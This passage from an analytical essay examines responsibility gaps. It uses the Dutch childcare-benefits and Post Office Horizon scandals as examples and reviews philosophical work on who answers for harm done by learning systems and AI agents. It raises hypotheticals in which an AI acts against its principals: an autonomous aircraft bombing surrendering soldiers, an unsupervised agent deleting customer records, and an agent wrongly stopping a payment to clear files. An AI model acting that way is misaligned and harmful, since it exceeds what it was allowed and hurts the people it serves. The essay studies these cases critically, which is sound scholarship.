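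Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation in January 2021. The tax authority is part of the state, which is immune from prosecution under Dutch law, and prosecutors saw no grounds to suspect individual officials of a crime. The data protection authority, another public body, fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognized roughly 40,000. In December 2024, Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

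### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, in 1999 and 2000. Subpostmasters, who were independent business owners, ran most branches. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded payment for almost any shortfall Horizon showed.

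Some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, a subpostmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a small outlying branch. The screen seemed to freeze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, making £24,000 appear to be missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Subpostmasters could not open for the next trading period without accepting the figures on the screen. Many therefore paid the difference from their savings, or signed accounts they knew to be wrong and so risked being charged with false accounting.

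About 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so the organization that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the suspects and decided whether to charge them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, but the records that might have contained such evidence belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 while pregnant. The public inquiry into the scandal later concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of it.

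The Post Office received many warnings. Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, disputed Horizon's figures until the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In July 2013, Second Sight, a firm of accountants hired by the Post Office, confirmed that Horizon had contained bugs. That month, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence it had used in prosecutions, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not disclose this advice to the people it had convicted, and their lawyers learned of it only in 2020.

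Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and compared the Post Office's defence of it to insisting that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more. The inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could produce errors.

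Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, forfeited an honour from the Queen in 2024 after a television drama revived public anger. Police were investigating several people for possible perjury and perverting the course of justice, but had charged nobody by the end of 2025. Fujitsu accepted in 2024 a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. By mid-2025, the government and the Post Office had paid victims more than £1 billion.

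### Responsible people were usually identifiable

The three countries took very different lengths of time to establish officially what had gone wrong. In the table, the Dutch case starts with the action against the Eindhoven families, though the rule had harmed some parents before then.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2015 | 2014 | About 2000 |
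| First major official finding | Federal Court, 2019 (4 years) | Ombudsman, 2017 (3 years) | High Court, 2019 (about 19 years) |
| Inquiry report | 2023 (8 years) | 2020 (6 years) | First volume, 2025 (about 25 years) |
| Consequences for named people | Official findings against four, with no formal penalty | Three politicians lost or gave up posts, besides the cabinet's resignation | One former executive lost an honour |
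| Criminal convictions of those responsible | None | None | None by the end of 2025 |

The number of named people who faced consequences depends on how "consequence" is defined. Bovens would include the damage to Withnell's and Wilson's reputations, since he does not require a formal sanction. Felicity de Somerville, the mother whose account the Australian agency emptied, called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Her judgment is understandable, because none of the four people named in Australia received a penalty comparable to the debts the scheme imposed on its victims.

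Despite these outcomes, some people were to blame. In Australia, investigators found that officials knew about the legal problem and hid it from people who could have stopped the scheme. At the Post Office, people with the authority to review prosecutions had evidence that a key witness was unreliable. They knew enough and had enough control to be blamed for what they did next. A programmer who made an ordinary mistake in Horizon is much less culpable than a manager who kept defending its figures after learning of such mistakes.

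Responsible people escaped punishment for more practical reasons. Some had retired before investigators reached them, and Australian officials could not be disciplined after they left. The evidence that persuaded the anti-corruption commission would have been inadmissible in a criminal trial. British police began a criminal investigation only in 2020, two decades after the first Horizon cases. An earlier finding would have made more sanctions possible in Australia and Britain, but the Dutch state would still have been immune.

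The Dutch scandal comes closest to a real responsibility gap. Parliament passed a strict law, the tax authority interpreted it harshly, and the highest administrative court approved that interpretation for years. An official who applied the rule could reasonably have thought it lawful, but that did not excuse ignoring parents' documents or using nationality to decide whom to suspect. After Palmen's memo and the Ombudsman's report in 2017, her superiors and the responsible ministers had a much weaker excuse. But none of them seems to deserve blame for everything that happened to tens of thousands of families, and the same is true of Withnell and Wilson. This leaves the remainder that Thompson describes in large disasters, even though individuals deserve plenty of blame.

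Bovens and Zouridis were right that automation gives great power to a few people far from the public. But senior officials made the most harmful choices in these cases, and those choices were not technical. They chose to rely on averages despite legal advice, to reclaim whole benefits over small errors, and to prosecute people on the evidence of accounts they could not check. Programmers could have corrected the software in any of the three countries, but only if someone with authority over it had been willing to admit it was wrong.

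## The responsibility gap attributed to AI

In Robodebt and Horizon, programmers wrote the instructions that the software followed, so someone who read the code could in principle have found the mistake. Many AI systems instead learn how to behave from data. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) argued that nobody may be responsible for the harm such systems cause. Most later writing on the subject starts from this paper.

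### Matthias's argument

Responsibility for an ordinary machine follows control over it. If someone lights a candle and carelessly burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine's operating manual marks the boundary, because it tells users what the machine will do and so lets them control it. Matthias thinks learning systems have no such boundary. His argument runs roughly as follows:

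1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. The makers and users of a learning system cannot control or foresee its particular actions well enough.
3. The system itself cannot be blamed.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias assumes that a machine cannot be blamed and spends most of the article on control and foresight. A programmer can inspect every line of ordinary code, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so engineers can only test it and watch what it does. A system that uses reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, may keep learning while people use it, in which case its makers have to permit the mistakes it learns from.

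One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this delay. In another example, a Mars rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how hard each stretch was to cross. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no such command, and the programmer's method was sensible.

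Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. But he concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. This concession is large because it means that someone who could not foresee a particular failure may still be to blame for putting the machine into use. Matthias does not show that such blame would always be too little.

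### Sparrow and autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible.

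His reason is different from Matthias's. He is concerned with machines that form and revise their own aims, and thinks a missile that merely finds its own way to a target raises no new ethical questions. He argues that the more an action comes from the machine's own aims, the less anyone else is responsible for it. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible either.

Sparrow also draws a different conclusion, that it is unethical to use a weapon if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He accepts that accidents will sometimes leave nobody responsible.

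The argument requires a machine independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility, but not independent enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to be in this "grey area". Such machines probably would not relieve the officer of responsibility. An officer who sends out soldiers known to kill prisoners is to blame for sending them, even though they act on their own aims. The same seems true of an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it may choose to attack people who have surrendered. If nobody could have expected such an attack, the officer has a better excuse.

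### Competing definitions

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow gives exact conditions for a responsibility gap. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, surveys later attempts. Johannes Himmelreich's definition has three conditions:

1. A merely minimal agent does *x*.
2. No one is responsible for *x*.
3. If a human being had done *x*, that person would have been responsible for it.

A minimal agent can pursue goals but cannot respond to moral considerations. Himmelreich includes this condition to exclude floods and landslides.

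Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that there is a gap only if it seems fitting to hold someone to account to a certain degree, and either nobody is a fitting candidate or the candidates deserve to be held to account to a lesser degree. Da Silva similarly defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility we can assign under leading theories and the amount we should assign according to "robust intuitions". On both views, a gap can exist even when some people are partly to blame, as in the Herald disaster. Himmelreich's definition, taken literally, excludes such cases.

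Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has conflated several problems. They distinguish four gaps and use "moral accountability" for roughly what other writers call answerability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fittingly be blamed | Nobody could have predicted or prevented a crash involving an automated car |
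| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis that relied on AI |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to a forum | A government relies on a private company's system that outsiders cannot examine |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize their duty to prevent harm and can fulfil it | Engineers consider only the technical benefits of a product |

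Da Silva objects that these problems have different causes and need different solutions. A law that made AI systems easier to explain might help citizens understand a decision but still leave nobody to blame for it. This is a reason to distinguish the four problems rather than call them all by one name. Danaher has added a "retribution gap", in which victims want someone punished but nobody deserves to be.

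### A storm, a car and a cancer test

Suppose a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions. The owner may want to blame someone, but this is not a responsibility gap under any of these definitions. Himmelreich's definition excludes it because a storm is not an agent, and Da Silva's excludes it because people have no robust intuition that anyone should be held responsible.

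A self-driving car is harder to judge. Suppose it fails to recognize a bend and kills someone, and its developers could not reasonably have predicted the error. Under Himmelreich's definition, whether there is a gap depends on the human driver to whom the car is compared. A driver who simply missed the bend would probably be negligent, so there is a gap, but a driver blinded by sudden sunlight might not be, so there is none. On the mismatch view, there is a gap if people still have good reason to think someone should be held to account. They might not have one if the car had been carefully tested and was much safer than human drivers. If nobody had tested it on bends, the developers would be negligent and the gap would shrink or disappear.

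Matthias's medical example is a poor one. A system looks for lung cancer in images of cells, in places where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms as a result. Some healthy patients are therefore told that they have cancer, which can cause them great distress and expense. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) treats a version of this case as an apparent gap.

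But Matthias himself says that the programmers were right to prefer the less dangerous error. If so, their choice was justified and there is no blame to assign. A human pathologist who followed the same cautious policy would not be to blame either, so there is no gap under Himmelreich's comparison. The patients are still owed an explanation, but the local staff may be unable to say why the system reported cancer. This is a gap in answerability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include in their list but a definition based only on blame leaves out.

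### Is the idea incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human being can be blamed for it. They use "artificial agent" for organizations as well as machines. Their argument has six steps:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
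2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it can be attributed.
5. So if blame is fitting, it can be attributed.
6. So the first two claims cannot both be true.

Strictly, they also need to assume that the artificial agent itself cannot be blamed. If it could be, blame would be both fitting and possible even though no human deserved any. Pettit thinks some companies can be blamed in this way.

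The more serious problem is with the claim that a reason to blame implies that blame is possible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks derive it from the principle that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it. This is plausible for actions, since nobody has a reason to swim across the Atlantic to save a drowning stranger. But blaming is almost always possible, since a victim can blame the programmer, however unfairly. In a responsibility gap, there is nobody who can *fittingly* be blamed. The principle concerns what people can do, so it doesn't show that a fitting target exists. Anyone who believes in gaps will deny that one always does.

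The principle itself can also be disputed. The legal philosopher John Gardner held that a reason does not "evaporate" when someone fails to act on it, even if it is now too late. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologize. Likewise, when there is nobody to blame, a reason to blame might survive as a reason to investigate or compensate. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that these are reasons to do things that are possible, so their principle stands. Even so, Gardner's view would explain why people feel that something is missing.

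The contradiction also depends on their definition. Köhler and his co-authors require only that blame *seems* fitting, and there is no contradiction in people's intuitions conflicting with the best theory of responsibility. So the six steps refute at most the stronger claim that blame really is fitting although nobody can fittingly be blamed.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see gaps too often. People tend to assume that a terrible outcome must be someone's fault. They also overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but could have decided earlier not to drive. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for a crash without being anywhere near it, and so may engineers whose negligence causes a self-driving car to crash.

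They also object to Sparrow's and Himmelreich's comparisons with an adult human being. They say that if a machine cannot respond to moral reasons, it is more like a young child, whom nobody would blame. This is a fair objection to assuming that the same amount of blame must exist whoever acts. But when a young child fires a gun, people ask who left it within reach, so the comparison with children also raises the question of which adults are responsible.

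### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers can design it to imitate moral control, for example by making a car slow down near children.

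They measure the shortfall by risk. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk even if he gets home safely. A sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes may not have exposed anyone to an unacceptable risk, however terrible the result. A control gap can therefore exist before any accident happens. The acceptable risk may also be lower for machines than for people, because people forgive some human weaknesses that engineers could avoid building into a machine.

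The people who design, build or regulate an artificial agent have a duty to close its control gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do this. The agent could become a true moral agent. Human operators could have enough understanding and power to correct it. Engineers could add safety barriers to prevent accidents or limit the damage. Or regulators could restrict where it operates, for instance by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

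This approach is practical because engineers and regulators can act on a control gap without first deciding whom to blame. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far in saying that a control gap in an artificial agent will result from a failure by the people who made or permitted the agent. A car could be dangerous in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Its makers would then have an excuse, even though the car lacked the control it should have had.

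In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the older concept in two, rather than simply dropping it as he had proposed before. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, much like the problem of many hands when that problem is only a lack of information. Investigators would face such a gap if a car's maker deleted the records of a crash. A control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed, as when the only person able to stop the car is a passenger who cannot see the road. The split gives investigators and designers clearer tasks, but it leaves out the case that troubled Thompson and Pettit, in which all the facts are known and the blame still seems too small for the harm.

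### Too much responsibility

Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm from AI usually leaves too many people responsible. He starts from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to call this bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. He owes the child's parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People have it if they caused or contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against, whether or not they were at fault.

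In one of his examples, Carol writes software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and the testers, regulators, safety consultants and others who contributed may be too. Adding more people does not excuse anyone, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible.

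Kiener argues that this creates a different problem, because it is impractical to demand answers from everyone involved but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. He suggests that one of the people involved could volunteer to answer for the harm, so the victims would not have to make an unfair choice.

Kiener's account fits the parent who has done nothing wrong but still owes the neighbour an explanation after their teenager breaks a greenhouse. It does not rule out gaps in blame, because a hundred people may each owe an answer while none of them deserves much blame, or any. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why blame is also needed, unless the answers show that someone was at fault. Answers may be enough after a true accident, but they are less satisfactory when many people were slightly careless, because the victims might hear a hundred apologies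 for small mistakes and still feel that nobody had answered for the whole harm.

### Would a gap matter?

Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". According to Da Silva, Königs counts a case as a gap only if nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous, and the harm did not come from carelessness or malice. He thinks few cases qualify, because most of the harm in supposed examples comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. He also rejects the idea that a gap requires a demand to hold somebody to account. Daniel Tigard argues instead that practices such as asking people for their reasons can deal with some apparent gaps in blame.

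Da Silva replies that people sometimes have good grounds for demanding more, and that people, too, may be unable to give reasons. Blaming the company would not always help, since several independent developers might build a system without forming an organization that could be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that if developers can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to be careful, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. These are good reasons to care about gaps, though penalties and insurance might address these problems without anyone being to blame.

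Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may create some gaps in blame, but compare them to the gap left when a bridge collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Society accepts that this occasionally happens. Simpson and Müller would accept AI systems too if the risk of failure is as low as technology allows and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers have agreed standards of care for bridges, while it is still disputed whether comparable standards are possible for AI.

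### What AI agents change

As of 2026, AI agents often work on long tasks without anyone approving each step, which makes Matthias's premise about control more plausible in one way. He had already warned that an agent may act where its maker cannot observe it and that people may discover a fault only much later. If an agent deletes a customer's records overnight and its user finds out in the morning, the user has had no chance to stop it.

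But the user did choose to leave it unsupervised. Someone decided which files the agent could change, how long it could run and which actions needed approval. Matthias groups together supervision that is impossible and supervision that costs too much, but these are very different excuses. A rural clinic without a pathologist cannot check a diagnosis. A company that turns off approvals to save staff time gave up control it had, so it may be indirectly to blame for what follows. An employee who has to use the agent with settings chosen by others has a better excuse. In 2023, The Irish Times reported Matthias's view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he too looks beyond individual programmers.

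His premise about foresight is now weaker. Many agents run on models that do not change while they work, so developers can test the same model that customers will use. Developers still cannot predict the model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters, and it may respond unexpectedly to an unfamiliar website or file. But they can measure how often it fails, and many publish the results.

Suppose tests show that an agent wrongly deletes records in one task out of 500, and a company runs it on 10,000 similar tasks. The company should expect about 20 such failures. If the tasks are independent, the chance of having none is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge, arguing that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility.

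He is right that the company cannot tell which records it will lose, but it can be to blame without knowing the exact failure or being certain that one will happen. Thompson asks only whether an executive should have known that this kind of mistake was probable, and here the company knows that it is almost certain. If it could cheaply have kept backups and did not, it is to blame. If it took every reasonable precaution and the benefits were worth the remaining risk, it has a justification. Either way, its failure to predict the particular deletion leaves no responsibility gap.

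Published failure rates also partly provide the standard of care that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci found missing. They show how often a system fails, though people still have to decide what rate is acceptable. The rates cover only the failures that someone thought to test for, on tasks like those in the test. Matthias's argument remains strongest for kinds of harmful action that careful developers and users had no reason to look for.

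## Whether the AI gap is the organizational gap again

Long before anyone built a learning machine, organizations did harm that none of their members had reason to expect. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI reduces to problems already familiar from organizations. The argument is a dilemma, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system either is a responsible agent or is not.
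2. If it is not, responsibility for its harms goes back to people. Many of them contributed in different ways, so this is the problem of many hands.
3. If it is, it resembles an organization that can be responsible in its own right, so this is the problem of collective agency.
4. So AI does not create a third problem.

In an extended abstract with the same title, Llorca Albareda (2024) also considers systems that are moral agents but bear no responsibility, and concludes that these too lead back to the problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda argues that the problem seems new partly because people habitually give each technology its own ethics. Llorca Albareda grants, however, that large databases and the criteria used in training are new things for people to be responsible for, and that AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

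If the argument succeeds, responsibility gaps would remain, since Thompson and Pettit both think organizations can do more harm than their members deserve blame for. But the remedies devised for organizations would be the natural ones to try on AI.

### The people behind the machine

Helen Nissenbaum, an American philosopher, connected computers with the problem of many hands eight years before Matthias's paper. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), she described four barriers to accountability. Many people contribute to a system, so none of them seems answerable for it. Developers treat bugs as an unavoidable hazard of programming. People blame the computer and stop looking for whoever is responsible. Companies claim ownership of their software but refuse liability for what it does.

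One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, and its maker had left out the independent hardware locks that protected patients in earlier models. The machine did not learn from data, yet all four barriers can arise around a machine like it. The excuse about bugs resembles Matthias's argument about foresight and fails for a similar reason. Developers may not know where the next error is, but they know there will be errors, so they have a reason to keep the locks.

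The people behind a modern AI system often work for different organizations. In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh described algorithmic supply chains, in which one company may train a model, another may sell access to it, a third may build a product on it, and a public office may use that product. Each organization can usually see only a small part of the chain. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) draw on this work to argue that no individual in such a chain has the standing to decide what should change in the whole system after a harm.

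Weber's remedy, a single head who answers for everything, can't be applied to AI because no one heads the whole supply chain. The same was true of many failures that didn't involve AI. Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters for NASA, and Fujitsu built Horizon for the Post Office. AI supply chains may be longer and harder to see into, but that is a difference of degree.

Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about large language models inside organizations. They argue that these models worsen the old problem of many hands, and that allocating responsibility requires considering all the agents involved, the levels at which they act and how they interact. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* likewise traces responsibility gaps to the way people structure delegation rather than to complexity. It compares AI with the Golem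 and other artificial servants of legend, whose makers gave them badly specified goals.

These works support the claim that many people are usually involved in an AI system. Reducing the AI gap to the organizational gap requires more than that, and it faces two difficulties.

Van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands as requiring a collective that is itself responsible, and several companies that merely buy from one another may not form one. The AI gap therefore reduces to the problem of many hands only under a looser definition, which covers any difficulty in allocating responsibility.

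The difference affects who can bear the remaining blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe an argument by the philosopher David Copp about an organization whose members all have excuses or justifications for a wrong. Since it seems implausible that nobody is to blame, Copp concludes that the organization itself must be a moral agent. Copp's solution does not work for a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons. The company that runs the machine might still be to blame, if it meets Pettit's conditions. If no such company exists, for example because a private person runs a freely available model, there may be no one left to blame.

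The other difficulty is that sometimes only one person is involved. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor who invents, builds and uses a diagnostic system alone. It makes a serious error, and the doctor cannot say why. They think the doctor is clearly the one who must answer to the patient, and conclude that gaps in ordinary cases come from many hands (the involvement of many people), not from a lack of knowledge or control.

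They are right that the doctor owes an answer. But if the doctor tested the system thoroughly, used it only where it outperformed other methods, and had no reason to expect this error, the doctor still owes an answer but deserves no blame, even if a human specialist who overlooked the same sign would have been careless. This is the gap that Himmelreich defines. It does not depend on the number of people involved, so the claim that AI gaps always reduce to the problem of many hands is false. Such lone inventors are rare, though, and most harm from AI involves many people.

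### The machine as an organization

The other half of the dilemma supposes that an AI system can be responsible. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defends the comparison with organizations that this supposition requires. On List's account, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes there, just as a company that wants larger profits and believes a new factory would bring them builds one.

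List argues that calling organizations agents is more than a figure of speech. Economists explain what firms do, and scholars of international relations explain what states do, by treating them as agents with goals. If an explanation requires some property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, as it is for gravity. The argument also applies to some AI systems, whose behaviour people predict by asking what they are trying to achieve, but not to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, because nobody explains anything by treating them as one agent. List also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, with people as components.

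List emphasizes that being an intentional agent is not enough for responsibility. He tentatively holds that AI systems, like companies, could be responsible under certain conditions. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had made them capable of moral agency or someone had agreed to accept liability for them.

The comparison with organizations does not settle whether an AI system can meet Pettit's three conditions for responsibility. A system that decides on benefits meets the first, because it faces choices that differ morally. A language model can also discuss whether stopping a payment would be fair, so it may seem to meet the second, the ability to judge which choice is better. It is much harder to show that the system meets the third, which requires these judgments to control what it does and not just appear in what it writes. But anyone who accepts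 Pettit's functionalism about companies cannot rule machines out just because they are machines.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, objects that machines and companies get their goals differently. Designers determine the beliefs and desires on which a machine acts, so the machine is like a person under covert manipulation, whose choices are not free. A company's founders also design it for a purpose, but Courtenage thinks the company escapes the objection because its choices depend on human members who act freely within its procedures. He concedes that a machine might also escape it if its designers specified only very general aims.

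Courtenage's objection is a good reason to doubt that the existence of responsible companies makes responsible machines likely, but it does not reveal a third problem. When one person covertly manipulates another into doing harm, the manipulator is usually to blame. If designers determine what a machine wants, they are the people to examine, and the case is again a problem of many hands. If they do not, the objection is much weaker.

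Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate repeats an even older dispute about responsibility itself. One view is that people are responsible because of facts about them, such as their control and knowledge, and that others should hold them responsible only if those facts are true. The other view, which goes back to P.F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, is that the practice of holding people responsible, including the resentment and gratitude involved, makes them responsible.

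Oimann and Tollon examine seven authors on AI. Those who believe in a gap ground responsibility in capacities such as autonomy, and Oimann and Tollon found no one who believes in the gap and grounds responsibility in social practices. This helps explain why Sparrow and Tigard reach different conclusions about similar machines. The debate on organizations divides in the same way. Thompson asks whether an official met the conditions for blame, while Pettit would sometimes treat an organization as responsible to help it become responsible. But Oimann and Tollon's finding does not establish that the AI gap reduces to the organizational one, because two debates can depend on the same theory of responsibility and still concern different problems.

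### What an office loses when a machine replaces an official

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks divide the people involved with an artificial agent into operators and enablers. Operators take part directly in the agent's decisions and actions, as teachers do in a school and police officers in a police force. Enablers design, build, permit or maintain the agent. Organizations have both, whereas a fully autonomous machine has only enablers.

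The AI gap differs in kind from the organizational gap. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment does a wrong act at that moment and could have done otherwise. When an autonomous system stops it, every human choice that contributed was made earlier and concerned something more general, such as which system to buy, so any blame is indirect. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks wrote in 2024 that machines able to act alone across a wide range of areas were rare, if they existed at all. AI agents now come close to doing this in many kinds of office work.

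Vallor and Vierkant emphasize that machines are not vulnerable to blame. They reject the usual account of what is special about AI, because people often lack knowledge and control too. Psychologists have found that people act under influences they do not notice and then sincerely give a mistaken reason for what they did, though some of these experiments are disputed. Language models also make up explanations of their own errors. People still hold each other responsible, and Vallor and Vierkant think this makes sense because being held responsible teaches people to do better. A doctor who sees how much a wrong diagnosis hurt a patient may check the next one with a colleague.

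This works only if the doctor can be hurt too, by shame, a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. Suppose instead that the patient uploads test results and a machine makes the same mistake. A medical professional, engineers and data scientists check a sample of its diagnoses from time to time. The patient does not know which of them should answer for the mistake, and perhaps none of them feels any obligation to this patient. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

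They say the gap is "hardly unique" to autonomous systems, since bureaucracies and companies also separate the people who act from the people who suffer. Their airline employee, who can only point a stranded passenger to an app, is in much the same position as the gate attendant in Davies's accountability sink. They think AI makes matters worse by taking over parts of tasks that one person used to do as a whole. Artists who would be ashamed to copy a colleague's work seem less ashamed when an image generator does it for them.

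The machine differs in kind from the doctor, but the arrangement around it differs only in degree from a large hospital. Vulnerability matters more to what blame achieves than to whether it is fitting. People reasonably blame officials who have died, although those officials can no longer learn from it. The gap is more serious on Vallor and Vierkant's view, which justifies blame by its effects.

People can also refuse an order or report it. Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger, and a few men in the police battalion Browning studied declined to take part in the shooting. Developers train many AI models to refuse some requests too. But copies of one model have had the same training, so if one accepts an order, the others usually will as well. Among 500 copies, it is likely that almost none or almost all will refuse. A fully automated process also leaves no person who might tell a journalist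 or object on grounds the organization did not choose. This makes the AI gap different in kind from the organizational one, though the difference becomes one of degree if people remain who can see what the system is doing.

Other supposed differences between AI and organizations are smaller. Matthias stressed that a learning system acts on patterns nobody wrote down, but much of what organizations do is also unwritten, as Bovens's "fatherless traditions" suggest. NASA, for example, came to tolerate damaged seals without anyone planning it. Investigators can ask engineers what they were thinking, though the engineers may misremember, whereas the numbers in a neural network mean little to anyone who reads them. This makes learned behaviour harder to investigate, but it does not create a new obstacle to blame.

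Copies can also repeat a mistake very quickly. If 40 caseworkers each misread a different rule, a claimant may still get one who reads the relevant rule correctly, and colleagues may notice that their decisions differ. When copies of a single model replace them and that model misreads a rule, everyone in the same situation gets the same wrong answer and nothing looks unusual. The harm can be much greater, but ordinary software can cause it too, as Robodebt did with simple arithmetic.

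### What becomes easier with a machine

Some differences favour AI. An office can record everything a system received and produced, whereas a caseworker's file contains only what the caseworker chose to write down. This is a difference of degree, and it depends on someone deciding to keep the records. Even a complete record may not show why the system acted as it did.

Testing is a bigger advantage. An auditor can give a model the same case 1,000 times, change only the date on which the form arrived, and see how often the decision changes. Nobody can do this with an official, who would remember the case and notice the test. This is close to a difference in kind between the AI gap and the organizational one. But testing has limits, because some systems give varying answers to the same question and a supplier may withdraw the version that made the decision.

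Correction can be faster too. Replacing the managers responsible for Challenger did not change NASA's habits, but an office that finds a fault in a model can replace every copy in a day. This is a difference of degree, since head offices have always been able to send new instructions to all their branches. A faulty correction also reaches every copy.

These advantages mainly help when someone is to blame but it is hard to find out who. They do not create blame where everyone took reasonable care, but they can weaken excuses. A manager who can rerun 1,000 decisions for a few dollars to see whether late post affected them, and never does, has a much poorer claim to ignorance than a manager in 1980 who had no way to run that test.

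### The benefits office with a learned model and with an AI agent

These differences are easier to weigh in the benefits office example. In each version below, the claimant's form again arrives in time but has not been scanned when the payment stops.

| | Original software | Learned model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops the payment | A rule that looks for a form in the database | A score for how likely it is that the claimant has not replied | An agent with instructions to clear all overdue reviews by the end of the month |
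| Where the mistake lies | The code treats "recorded" as "received" | The training data count past stoppages as correct unless someone appealed | The instructions reward closed files and do not require a check with the post room |
| How someone could find it | Read the code | Compare the scores of similar claimants whose forms came early and late | Give the agent trial cases with forms waiting in the post room |

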